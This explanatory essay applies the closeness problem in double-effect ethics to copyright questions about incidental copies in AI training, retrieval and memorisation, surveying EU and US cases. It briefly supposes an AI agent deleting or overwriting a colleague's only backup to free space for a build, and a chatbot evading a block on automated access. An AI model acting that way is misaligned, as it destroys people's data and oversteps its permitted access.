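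McMahan argues that replies of this kind make the doctrine forbid too much. Suppose my only defence against a murderous attacker is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Aquinas's followers say I may do so if I intend only to stop the attacker and merely foresee the death. But if killing is the terror bomber's way of making people seem dead, then killing is also my way of stopping the attacker, and the doctrine would forbid me to fire.

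Another reply appeals to the identity of actions. Suppose a surgeon can save a woman in labour only by crushing the foetus's skull. Anscombe and Donald Davidson hold that if you do one thing by doing another, you perform one action that can be described in two ways. On this view, crushing the skull is the same action as killing the foetus, which may suggest that a surgeon who intends the crushing also intends the killing.

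Bennett shows that a person can intend an act without intending to kill, even when the act is a killing. A man pulls a trigger without meaning to harm anyone and kills his wife. His pulling the trigger was his killing her, but he intended only to pull the trigger. Inferring the intention to kill from the intention to act would also count too many deaths as intended. Fitzpatrick reports Davis's objection that diverting a trolley onto a side track is, by the same reasoning, killing the person on that track. The bystander who throws the switch would then intend the death, although defenders of double effect usually treat it as a side effect.

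The philosopher William FitzPatrick suggested a more careful test in 2006. We can't intend one state of affairs and merely foresee another, on his view, if we know that the first naturally *constitutes* the second rather than just causing it. For a man on a trolley track, being hit hard enough to stop the trolley constitutes being hurt, whereas moving a switch only causes someone further down the line to be hurt.

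This gives a plausible answer for version A. If the agent knows that the backup is the only copy, deleting it constitutes destroying the data, so the agent can't intend one without the other. If the agent knows that a second copy exists, deleting the backup doesn't destroy the data.

Version B is a counterexample. Suppose the agent knows that the shared folder already contains a backup with the same name as its output. Saving the output there under that name constitutes replacing the backup. The agent intends to save its output there, so on this account it also intends to destroy the backup, even though losing the backup does nothing for the build.

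Lawrence Masek tries to avoid relying on closeness. On his account, people intend their ends and whatever they believe belongs to the causal sequence leading to those ends. Masek thinks the sequence includes the harm to the man on the footbridge but not the harm to the person on the side track. Fitzpatrick finds the idea of a causal sequence rather vague, and it is no clearer in the backup case. Removing the file leads to free space and then to a finished build. The colleague's loss of the data also results from removing the file, but it leads to nothing the build needs.

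### Asking what the actor intended for the victim

Quinn's direct agency requires only that the actor deliberately involve the victims, so it covers the terror bomber whether or not he intends anyone's death. Fitzpatrick turns this into a test of whether the victim's involvement was necessary for the actor's goal. Quinn was concerned with people, but if we apply the test to the backup file, deleting it in version A is direct agency and overwriting it in version B is indirect.

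Fischer and colleagues argue that the closeness problem comes back when we ask how the involvement must lead to the harm. In one example, Jack wants to ask Mary out without Sam watching, so he lies to Sam to get him to leave the library for a coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack involved Sam in something for his own purposes, and it led to Sam's death, so this seems to be direct agency even though Jack had no idea Sam would be harmed.

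Quinn could answer that the harm must come from exactly the aspect of Sam's involvement that Jack needed. Jack needed Sam to be out of the library, but the drive killed him. This answer excuses the terror bomber too, because he needed the civilians only to seem dead, but they were harmed by actually being killed. Adding that the actor must foresee the harm doesn't help. If Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing nearby and expects one to kill Sam, Quinn has to call this direct agency, even though Sam's death is still no use to Jack.

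In another of their examples, a bomber's plane produces an optical illusion when it turns towards the city, which convinces the enemy leaders that the city is gone. Once the plane has turned, an automatic process also drops the bombs, and nobody can stop it. The bomber needs only the illusion and doesn't need to involve the civilians, so on Quinn's definition his agency seems to be indirect. Fischer and colleagues think that killing the civilians is no easier to justify in this case than in one where the leaders have to see the bombs explode.

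Quinn's distinction also depends partly on what actually happens. Suppose we send Mary, who suspects nothing, to carry a box away from some valuable books, knowing that the box contains a bomb that will probably kill her. She carries it away and the bomb kills her, so our agency is direct. Now suppose we send her to put the books in a protective steel case instead, again expecting the bomb to kill her, but she forgets her instructions, carries the bomb away and dies. Our agency is indirect in this case, because she never did what we intended and so our intended act didn't contribute to her death. Mary's mistake seems to make our conduct easier to justify, although our attitude to her death was the same.

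McMahan's revision avoids this problem because it depends only on what the actor intends and believes. It applies when someone intends to affect or involve a person, and at least one of the intended effects on that person meets one of these conditions:

- it is itself bad for the person,
- the actor believes that it is harmful under another description, or
- the actor believes that it is enough to cause significant harm, or a high probability of it.

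The terror bomber intends bombs to land on people and believes this will kill or injure them. It doesn't matter whether he also intends them to be dead. If we extend the idea to property, the agent in version A intends to remove a colleague's file, and the deletion counts against it if it believes there is no other copy. In version B, it doesn't intend anything to happen to the file.

McMahan's definition still needs exceptions because it covers cases such as summoning a juror. McMahan adds that some facts cancel the usual objection, such as the victim's consent, guilt, or duty to do what the actor intends for them. People may disagree about when these exceptions apply. The definition also seems to exclude the bomber who relies on an optical illusion, because he doesn't strictly intend any effect on the civilians.

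### No agreed solution

Nelkin and Rickless defend the doctrine in *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014), but in 2015 they argued that existing solutions to the closeness problem fall short. *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017) replies to them. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, also tries to answer the objection, while acknowledging that a criterion of closeness is extremely hard to specify. A more recent survey, *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, combines two versions of the objection into a dilemma and concludes that nobody has solved it.

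Perhaps we don't need a theory to tell a means from a side effect. *What have I done?* proposes that the content of an intentional action depends on our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing it. Nobody would ordinarily describe dropping a bomb on a crowd as making people look dead for a while. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* examines how far the common-sense concept of intention can support applying double effect consistently.

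Bennett accepts that people can usually agree case by case, and thinks this is enough for everyday talk about means but not to support a basic moral principle. Agreement is also least likely where people most need a test. Moralists who argue about the surgeon share an ordinary understanding of crushing a skull but still disagree about whether the surgeon intends a death. Ordinary understanding helps even less with software, where "deleting a file" may mean destroying the data, moving the file to a recycle bin or removing one of several copies.

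### What an investigator would have to find out

The failure test in Bennett's form and Bratman's three roles can both still be used to classify an effect once we have described it. The failure test requires knowing the actor's goal and beliefs about causes, while Bratman's roles require knowing the rest of the actor's plans and what the actor would have done if something had gone wrong. Anscombe's question is quicker to apply, but the reliability of the answer depends on the actor's honesty and self-knowledge. None of these tests determines which description of the effect we should use.

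An investigator can reduce the disagreement by settling on a description in advance. In the backup case, the investigator would ask separately whether the agent planned to remove the file from the disk and whether it expected the colleague to lose the data as a result. The investigator can answer the first question from the agent's plan, but answering the second also requires knowing what information the agent had about other copies when it deleted the file.

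## When is a copy made during AI training or retrieval merely incidental?

Computers copy things all the time, so legislators had to decide in advance how copyright law would treat those copies. A browser can't display a photograph without first storing it in memory, and a program can't analyse an article without loading it. Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive gives authors control over "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent" copying of their work. On its own, this would make reading a web page an infringement unless the author had agreed to it. Article 5(1) therefore allows some temporary copies without permission, provided they are "transient or incidental".

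### The five conditions in Article 5(1)

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, divides Article 5(1) into five conditions. A copy must meet all five to qualify for the exception, and the Court reads them strictly because the exception limits an author's rights.

- The copy is temporary.
- It is transient or incidental.
- It is an integral and essential part of a technological process.
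- Its sole purpose is to enable either a lawful use of the work or an intermediary's transmission of it between other people in a network.
- It has no independent economic significance.

The Court explained much of what this means in a dispute between Danish newspaper publishers and Infopaq, which monitored the press for its clients. Infopaq's staff scanned each newspaper page into an image file. Software turned the image into a text file and searched it for a client's keywords. Whenever it found one, it saved the keyword with the five words on either side and printed the result. The software deleted the image file after converting it and the text file after searching it, but the printout remained.

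In its 2009 judgment (C-5/08), the Court held that a copy is transient only if it lasts no longer than the process needs to work properly, and if the process deletes it automatically once it has served its purpose. The image and text files could pass this test, but the printout couldn't, because it would last until somebody chose to throw it away. Using only eleven words per extract was no defence, since even eleven words can be protected if they express the author's own creative choices.

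The Court explained the remaining conditions in a second ruling on Infopaq in 2012. A copy is an integral and essential part of a process if the process couldn't function correctly and efficiently without it. People may start or finish the process by hand, for example by putting newspapers into the scanner. A use is lawful if the author has authorised it or if the law doesn't restrict it, and the law didn't restrict Infopaq's writing of article summaries. A copy has independent economic significance if it brings in a profit beyond what the lawful use earns. Working faster doesn't count as an extra profit.

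The test for whether a copy is incidental was set in 2014, in a British case about people who read press-monitoring reports on a website (C-360/13). A reader's computer makes one copy of the page on the screen and another in the browser's cache, which stores recently visited pages so that they load faster. The cached copy may remain long after the reader leaves the page, until newer material replaces it, so it may not be transient. The Court decided that this didn't matter because the cached copy is incidental. It neither exists nor has a purpose independently of the process of viewing web pages.

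Lawyers' use of "incidental" therefore differs from the philosophers' idea of a side effect. The reader's plan to read the page would fail if the browser couldn't display it, so the on-screen copy is a means under Duff's failure test. The third condition requires an exempt copy to be useful to the process. If a bug made Infopaq's software leave a duplicate of every article in a folder, the duplicates would be a by-product, and Article 5(1) wouldn't protect them because the process would have worked just as well without them.

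So Article 5(1) exempts only copies that serve a single permitted purpose. To apply it, a judge has to decide where the technological process begins and ends, because a copy that is part of a long process may come before the start of a shorter one.

### The download in Kneschke v LAION

In *Kneschke v LAION*, the Regional Court of Hamburg had to decide whether a copy made for an AI dataset was merely incidental. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, had sued LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes datasets for training AI, over one picture. The court decided the case on 27 September 2024. *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025) translates the judgment and comments on it.

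In the second half of 2021, LAION began with an existing list of image web addresses, each paired with a text description. It downloaded the images and used software to check whether each description matched its image. It discarded the poor matches and recorded the web address, description and some other information for the rest in a new table. The resulting dataset, LAION-5B, has 5.85 billion image-text pairs and is free to download. It contains links to the images, not the images.

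Kneschke's photograph went through all these steps. LAION had downloaded a watermarked version from a stock photo agency's website. Both sides agreed that the download was a copy but disagreed about whether LAION had later deleted the file.

LAION argued that Article 5(1), which Germany has adopted as section 44a of its Copyright Act, covered the download. The court held that the copy was neither transient nor incidental. It wasn't incidental because LAION had downloaded the images specifically to analyse them. In Pesch's translation, the court called the download a "conscious and actively controlled procurement process" that came before the analysis.

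The court's stronger reason for distinguishing LAION's download from a cached web page is that the download came before the analysis. A browser makes its cached copy while showing the page, and the reader can't make that copy in any other way. LAION could have downloaded all the images and never analysed them, analysed them a year later, or used them for something else. The fact that LAION acted consciously can't be what distinguishes the two, because someone who clicks on a link also consciously fetches a page to read it.

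But this depends on treating the analysis as the whole process. LAION could describe the process as building a table of checked links, from fetching each image to recording its address. The download would then be a step in that process, with no purpose outside it. Article 5(1) doesn't specify which description to use. In the British case the Court of Justice counted fetching a page as part of viewing it, whereas the Hamburg court separated fetching an image from examining it. This resembles the closeness problem, except that the judges disagree about how much to include in the process rather than in the harm.

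### If someone programmed the deletion, is it automatic?

The court's reason for denying that the copy was transient is harder to defend. LAION said its software deleted the files automatically, but the court replied that the deletion wasn't "user-independent" because it resulted from LAION's "deliberate programming" of the analysis.

Every automatic deletion happens because somebody deliberately programmed it. Engineers decided when a browser should clear its cache, and a programmer wrote the instruction that deleted Infopaq's image files. If programming a deletion counted as human intervention, no copy would be transient, and half of the second condition would have no effect.

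In Infopaq, the Court of Justice didn't distinguish between people who write software and people who only use it. Infopaq ran its own data-capture process, and the Court still said that the image and text files might be transient as long as the computer deleted them automatically. This weighs against defending the argument on the ground that LAION set up its own analysis, while someone reading a web page didn't program the browser. The distinction would also have odd results. If two companies ran the same program on the same images, the copies would be transient for the company that bought the program but not for the company that wrote it.

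The Infopaq test depends on whether a person has to act *each time* for the copy to disappear. Somebody has to throw away each printout, whereas a running program deletes each image file automatically. Under this reading, the programmer's intention isn't a problem, because it is the reason the copies reliably disappear.

The court mentioned a better reason for its conclusion only in passing. LAION hadn't said how long it kept the files, so nobody can tell whether the copies lasted longer than the process needed. LAION would therefore have failed the Infopaq test even if it had deleted the files automatically.

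The two readings would lead to different results if LAION's software had loaded each image into working memory, compared it with its description in a fraction of a second, and then overwritten it with the next image. The copy still wouldn't be transient on the Hamburg court's reasoning, because LAION programmed the software to do this. It almost certainly would be transient on the ordinary reading of Infopaq, although LAION would still have to meet the other conditions.

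The same goes for much of what happens during training. A developer typically stores a large collection of text on disk, cleans it, and converts it into numbers that stand for words or parts of words. The computer then loads small batches into memory, adjusts the model so that it predicts the text slightly better, and replaces each batch with the next. There is a good case that the batches in memory are transient, but not the collection on disk, which developers often keep for months and use to train several models. Even the batches might fail the fourth condition, because people dispute whether training is a lawful use, or the fifth, because the model they help to produce may be very valuable.

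### An exception for deliberate copies

LAION won anyway, because newer rules allow people to make some copies deliberately and keep them for a while. Text and data mining means using software to analyse digital material to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive permits anyone, including a company, to copy works for mining and to keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. The two main conditions are that the person has lawful access to the works and that the rightholder hasn't expressly reserved the right to mine them. For material publicly available online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Article 3 has a separate exception for scientific research, which rightholders can't opt out of.

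Under the preamble to the 2019 directive, Article 5(1) still applies to mining that involves only fleeting copies, so the newer exceptions are needed for copies that go further. LAION's deliberate downloading of the images doesn't count against it under Article 4, because that exception requires copies to be made "for the purposes of" text and data mining. A company that downloaded the same photographs by accident would find it harder to rely on the exception than one that planned to analyse them.

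The Hamburg court accepted that LAION's download was for text and data mining, because LAION wanted to know whether pictures matched their descriptions, which is information about a correlation. Kneschke objected that the exception covers only information hidden in data, and that AI developers want the creative content itself, ultimately to make competing products. The court doubted that hidden information and creative content could be separated so clearly. It left open whether training a model counts as text and data mining, because LAION had only prepared a dataset.

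It was harder to tell whether the photographer had opted out. Since at least January 2021, the stock agency's website had stated in ordinary English that visitors must not use automated programs to download, index, scrape or cache its content. The regional court thought this was probably machine-readable enough to count as an opt-out, which would have taken away LAION's protection under Article 4. It didn't have to decide, because it found that the research exception covered the download. Preparing a dataset for later research counted as research, and LAION gave the dataset away for free. The exception applied even though companies also used the dataset.

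On 10 December 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the judges agreed with the lower court about the research exception but went further, holding that the text and data mining exception also covered the download, because Kneschke hadn't shown that machines in the second half of 2021 could interpret the agency's warning. They left open whether that exception covers training itself, and allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

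Whether LAION's copy was incidental therefore did not affect the outcome. The result depended on why LAION made the copy, what kind of organisation it was, and whether software could interpret a sentence on a website. Some of these are easier to check than whether a download was part of a process or came before it, but they also create problems. For example, on the appeal court's approach, the same English sentence might have no effect in 2021 but be a valid opt-out a few years later, once ordinary crawlers (programs that collect web pages) can reliably interpret it.

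It is also unclear how much of the AI pipeline the exception covers. The EU adopted it in 2019, when lawmakers couldn't fully anticipate how generative AI would develop. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright scholars, accepts that the exception may cover some training operations but "certainly not all aspects or stages" of a system's life, from assembling a dataset to generating an image or text. A company that can rely on the exception to analyse an article may need another justification to show the article to a user.

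### An incidental copy is still a copy

A more ambitious argument for AI developers is that training doesn't involve copying in the legal sense, so they would need no exception. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study with funding from Google, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue that training as such isn't reproduction, because it encodes statistical patterns and doesn't fix the author's protected expression. They also say that more evidence about the exact technical steps would be valuable.

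A July 2025 article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog takes the opposite view. It argues that training usually requires copying protected text into the system's memory for analysis, and that this is reproduction even if the system doesn't store the text permanently.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Bonadio and Guadamuz describe what the training process leaves behind in the model, while the *Verfassungsblog* article describes what goes into the computer's memory beforehand. Both descriptions could be accurate. Someone who learns French grammar from a photocopied textbook may end up with no copy of the textbook in their head, but there was still a photocopy. (Whether the model itself can contain a copy is a separate question, which a Munich court answered in the affirmative for song lyrics in *GEMA v OpenAI*.)

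In March 2026, Nicholas Emiliou, one of the Advocates General who advise the Court of Justice, took the view that an incidental copy is, in principle, still a copy. The case wasn't about AI training (C-579/24). Article 2 covers temporary and indirect copies in any form, and has no exception for unimportant ones. The fact that a copy was incidental can matter under Article 5(1), but only as a reason to excuse the copy.

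This is similar to the distinction between causing a harm and having to answer for it. Calling a copy incidental is a way of justifying it, and whoever made the copy must show that the justification applies. A developer who says "we only copied it along the way" has therefore admitted copying it, and must still meet the other four conditions or find another exception.

### What Szpunar concludes about training

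*Like Company v Google Ireland* (C-250/25) is the first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news websites, claims that Google used its articles to train the large language models behind its chatbot Gemini, and that Gemini reproduced the articles in its answers. The claim relies on an EU right that lets press publishers control certain online uses of their publications, not on copyright in the articles.

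In a comment to the Court, the European Copyright Society called the reference "factually murky" and urged the judges to be cautious about using this case to settle the law. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training isn't an online use of a press publication.

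He answered them anyway, in case the Court disagreed. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) concludes that using protected works to train a large language model involves reproducing them. It considers training together with the steps before it, and treats the finished model as a separate question. Szpunar warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional.

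Szpunar then finds that the text and data mining exception, read in light of its wording, context and purpose, generally permits the copies. He also considers the "three-step test", under which exceptions may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightholder. Kneschke had argued under this test that AI products would replace the people whose work went into them, but Szpunar thinks the test doesn't require a narrower reading of the exception.

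Two limits remain, according to *EuGH-Gutachten*, Cornelißen's (2026) summary of the opinion. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or get around technical protections. They must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts opt-outs made through robots.txt, a common file that specifies what crawlers may collect from a website. Even a reservation in a website's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. For checking whether a developer has respected an opt-out, he refers rightholders to the summary of training data that the EU's AI Act requires providers of large models to publish.

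If the Court agrees, most arguments about whether a training copy is transient will no longer matter in practice in the EU. The batch in memory and the collection on disk will both be lawful if the developer had lawful access and nobody had opted out. If somebody did opt out, the exception won't cover either copy. The developer could then fall back on Article 5(1) and argue that each copy lasted only a moment, but that argument is weakest for the stored collection, which most developers rely on.

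### When a chatbot fetches an article

Training copies are made once, long before anyone asks the chatbot a question. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the chatbot also fetches current web pages after receiving a question and uses them to write its answer. This may involve copying the pages temporarily.

Like Company's example is an article that one of its websites published in July 2023, which reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Gemini to summarise the article. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Gemini described a 25-metre pool on the Tihany peninsula and critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment, none of which the article had mentioned.

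Szpunar concludes that the technical copies a chatbot makes during retrieval are "legally relevant or freely permitted", depending on the circumstances. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives two factors that determine whether the use of an article falls under the publisher's reproduction right. One is whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for example by evading a paywall. The other is whether the answer only reports the article's facts or recognisably reuses its wording, to the point where the user no longer needs to read the original.

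Suppose three chatbots answer the question about Kozsó's plan. The first reads the free article and says, in its own words, that the singer wants to bring dolphins to the lake. The second gives the same answer, but gets the article by evading a block on automated access. The third reads the free article and repeats so much of its wording that nobody would bother to click the link. All three may hold the same text in memory for the same fraction of a second, to produce the same kind of answer. On Szpunar's approach, the first is free to do this, while the second and third may infringe the publisher's right.

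Under these factors, a judge looks at how the chatbot got the article and what the user received, and doesn't have to decide whether the copy was a by-product of answering the question. How the chatbot got the article is fairly easy to establish from technical records, but there is more room for disagreement about what the user received, because readers differ in how much of an article they want. Someone who only wanted to know whether there would be dolphins doesn't need the original after reading one sentence, but Szpunar wouldn't count giving them that sentence as infringement, since anyone is free to repeat facts.

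Szpunar also rejects Google's argument that publishers implicitly agree to this use by making their articles freely accessible. Paraphrasing isn't automatically a defence either. But according to Rijo, Szpunar thinks the dolphin answer itself probably doesn't infringe Like Company's right.

A provider can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that the software wrote the answer. In Szpunar's view, the provider is responsible if the infringing uses are inherent to its business model, or if it hasn't taken suitable measures to prevent them. So a company could be responsible for copied wording it never wanted if it could have been expected to do more to prevent it. This is closer to negligence than to direct intent, because failing to take precautions matters even if the copying didn't serve the company's purposes.

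Szpunar's opinion doesn't bind the Court. In late November 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation.

### What was the copy for?

American law has no close equivalent of Article 5(1), so AI developers usually rely on fair use, a general defence that requires a court to weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. A copy can be deliberate, complete and long-lasting and still be fair use.

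The leading case on intermediate copies is *Sega v Accolade*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1992. Accolade wanted to make games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence. It bought a console and three Sega games, converted the games' machine code into a form that programmers could read, and printed it out. Its staff studied the printouts to find out what a game needed to run on the console. They wrote these requirements up in a manual, which other programmers used to write new games.

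In Sega v. Accolade, the court held that a copy can infringe even if it is only an intermediate step, because American copyright law, like Article 2 of the EU directive, applies to copies made at any stage of the copier's work. But it found Accolade's copying to be fair use. Copying the code was the only way to get at the functional requirements, which copyright doesn't protect, and Accolade had a legitimate reason for wanting them. The copies were plainly a means to an end, and this helped Accolade because the court judged them by their purpose.

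AI developers have relied on the same reasoning, with mixed results. The legal technology company Ross trained a search tool on material based on the headnotes, or short summaries of points of law, in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database. Ross pointed out that its tool didn't show the headnotes to users. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware, Stephanos Bibas, rejected its fair use defence. He distinguished cases like *Sega* because they involved computer code, which had to be copied to reach the ideas in it. Ross didn't need to copy the headnotes to find the law, and it was building a competitor to Westlaw. Ross appealed the decision.

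In *Bartz v Anthropic*, authors sued the AI company Anthropic for copying their books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate collections. It had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. It kept the files in a central library and selected books from it to train its models, making further copies as it cleaned the text and converted it into numbers.

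In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled on each use separately. He found that copying books to train the models was fair use because training was highly transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the original books. The authors hadn't claimed that Anthropic's chatbot gave infringing text to users. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced each paper copy with a digital one. But keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic intended to keep books in the library even if it decided never to train on them, so the library had a purpose beyond training.

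This comes close to the question in C-360/13 of whether a copy has a purpose independent of the process it belongs to. Alsup could answer it from what Anthropic had done with the books it wasn't using for training, which is better evidence than a statement of the company's intentions when it downloaded them. He also doubted that piracy would be acceptable even if a company immediately used the pirated copies for training and then discarded them. A short lifespan, which EU law requires of a transient copy, might therefore not have protected Anthropic.

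The distinction between the pirated library and the training copies had large financial consequences. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books, to settle the claims over the library before trial.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same federal district treated a similar download differently. In *Kadrey v Meta*, authors complained that Meta had taken their books from pirate collections to train its Llama models. They wanted Judge Vince Chhabria to assess the downloading separately from the training. Chhabria held that he had to consider the downloading in light of its ultimate purpose, training, and that because the training was highly transformative, the downloading was too. He ruled for Meta on this part of the case, mainly because the authors hadn't produced good evidence of harm to the market for their books. He warned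 that authors with better evidence might often win.

The facts differed, since Alsup had evidence that Anthropic wanted a general library as well as training material. But the judges also disagreed about whether acquiring a book and training on it are one use or two. The Hamburg court faced the same choice and treated LAION's download as separate from its analysis. Alsup and Chhabria could agree that a company downloaded a book in order to train on it and still disagree about whether that purpose justified the download.

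## Does it matter that a model memorised protected text unintentionally?

LAION and Anthropic copied photographs and books on purpose, but nobody decides that a language model should memorise a particular novel. A model has memorised training material when it retains the material in a form from which someone can reproduce it. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe an extreme case from their own earlier experiments. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B a snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the model generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book.

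A developer's natural defence is that the model memorised the protected text by accident. This defence works only if memorisation is a by-product of training and the law treats accidental copying more leniently than deliberate copying.

### How text ends up in a model

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. Given some text, it uses them to calculate a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Each training step makes the token that actually came next in the training text slightly more probable. After training, most sentences still have many plausible continuations. But if a passage appears often enough in the training data, the model can give each correct token a probability close to 1.

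Small differences in the probability of each token matter because the probabilities multiply. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.999 will produce a particular 50-token passage about 95% of the time. At 0.87 per token, it will do so about once in a thousand tries. At 0.4, the chance is about one in a hundred billion billion.

Researchers measure memorisation by extraction, which means prompting a model to reproduce its training data. They might enter 50 tokens from a book and check whether the model continues with the next 50. If they always take the most probable token, they should get the same answer every time. If they pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, they can estimate how many attempts it would take to extract a passage. To rule out lucky guesses, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues also tested books published after the model's training, such as sequels.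 Passages from these books had probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶, so a passage that appears once in a thousand tries is almost certainly memorised.

The results vary greatly from book to book. Llama 3.1 70B also produced hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from its first sentence. When the researchers tried the same with Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was in the training data too, the model wrote new prose. Models memorise an estimated 0.1% to 10% of their training sequences, depending on the model, the data and the method. A failed extraction doesn't prove the text is absent from the model, because a different prompt might have worked.

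GPT-type models have a limited capacity to memorise, which Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They use "unintended memorization" for what a model retains about its specific training set rather than about general patterns, although their measurement has nothing to do with anyone's intentions. Lemley and Cooper caution that the figure comes from small models trained under particular conditions, so it may not apply to commercial ones.

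The figure is also easy to misuse, because a model without room for all its training data can still have room for some books in full. Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, calculates that a model with a billion parameters would have room for about 450 megabytes, far less than its training data, and infers that models can't store entire works verbatim. But a 300-page novel takes up about half a megabyte as plain text, so hundreds of novels would fit.

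### Is memorisation really a by-product?

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, first posted in 2019, that an accurate model may have to memorise rare cases. Suppose a programmer trains a model to identify birds from 1,000 photographs, and 200 of the species appear in only one photograph each. The model can't learn a general pattern from one example, so it can either memorise the label or ignore it. Ignoring it does little harm to accuracy if nobody photographs that species again, but many collections have a long tail, meaning that the rare kinds add up to a large share of the total. If each of the 200 species accounts for one in a thousand future photographs, a model that ignored them would get about a fifth of future photographs wrong.

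Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested this on image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They counted an example as memorised if models tended to label it correctly when it was in the training data but not when it was left out. Removing the memorised examples and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Memorising those examples was therefore a means to accuracy, at least in the causal sense.

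Memorising a label differs from memorising a whole photograph, though. In text, the equivalent of a label might be a fact that appears only once, such as an obscure composer's date of birth. To answer a question about the date, a model needs to retain the date but not the wording of the sentence that contained it, and copyright protects only the wording.

Brown and colleagues (2021) make it harder to separate deliberate steps from incidental by-products. They proved that for some prediction tasks, any sufficiently accurate model must encode nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including details that turn out to be irrelevant. When the training data contain only one example of a kind, there is no way to tell in advance which of its details will matter. Memorising them all is then a means to accuracy, just as keeping every receipt is a means of preparing for a tax audit,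 even if most of the receipts are never needed.

This argument doesn't fit most of the text that people sue over, because that text isn't rare. Lee and colleagues found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022) that removing repeated passages from the training data made models produce memorised text about ten times less often, with no loss of accuracy. A model may learn something about language from the first copy of a song lyric, but the five-hundredth mostly makes it more likely to reproduce that song. Developers can remove much of this memorisation and still get what they wanted, so the memorisation is a side effect by Duff's failure test.

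For some texts, though, reciting them accurately is part of what the developer is selling, because users expect a chatbot to be able to quote the Lord's Prayer or the American constitution.

### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, a German organisation that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". The Munich Regional Court's judgment of 11 November 2025, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), sets out the facts. OpenAI's training data had included the lyrics. When GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a particular song were, it answered with versions of the lyrics without searching the web.

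The court held that the models themselves contained copies. Nobody could point to a separate record of "Atemlos" among the weights, but the court didn't think this mattered, because a simple prompt was enough to make the lyrics readable again.

Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court also applied the text and data mining exception to assembling the training data but not to the copies in the model, because those copies did nothing to prepare for an analysis. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the judgment as permitting training as long as it doesn't lead to memorisation.

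The Munich court said that if "state-of-the-art technology" (Open Future's translation) can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. The lack of any effective precaution usually helps the defendant in a negligence claim, but here it counted against the developer, who could still have chosen not to train on the works.

OpenAI was liable for ChatGPT's answers as well, because it controlled the system. The court accepted that a user who provokes an infringing answer may be responsible instead, but it didn't regard asking for a song's lyrics as provocation.

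### Were the lyrics an incidental inclusion?

EU law allows member states to permit the incidental inclusion of a work in "other material", such as a poster in the background of a film scene. This exception is separate from the one for transient or incidental copies. The German version, section 57 of the Copyright Act, covers works that are an insignificant accessory to the main subject of the copying. The consultancy PwC reports that the Munich court refused to apply it to memorised lyrics.

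According to Wyczik, the court reasoned that a work can be included incidentally only in another work, and that a model isn't a work. Wyczik objects that the directive refers to "other material", and the French version to "un autre produit" (another product). In Wyczik's view, memorisation should qualify as incidental inclusion if it is unintentional and rare, and if the model's main function isn't to reproduce protected works. Developers want models to generalise, and there are far better ways to store lyrics.

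The point about wording is a good one, but it shows only that a model could include a work incidentally. Whether an inclusion is incidental doesn't depend on whether anyone intended it. A poster in a film shot can be incidental even if the director noticed it and decided to leave it in. If someone presses the shutter by accident and the photograph shows nothing but a protected painting, the painting's inclusion is unintended but not incidental.

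Germany's Federal Court of Justice used a different test in a 2014 case about a painting shown in a furniture catalogue's pictures. It asked whether an average viewer would notice if someone removed or replaced the work. On this test, Wyczik has a reasonable case about the model, since very few users would notice if GPT-4 could no longer recite "Atemlos". But Wyczik also wants the defence to cover memorised text in a chatbot's answers, and the defence fails there. A user who asks for a song's lyrics would certainly notice if they were missing, and the answer contains little else.

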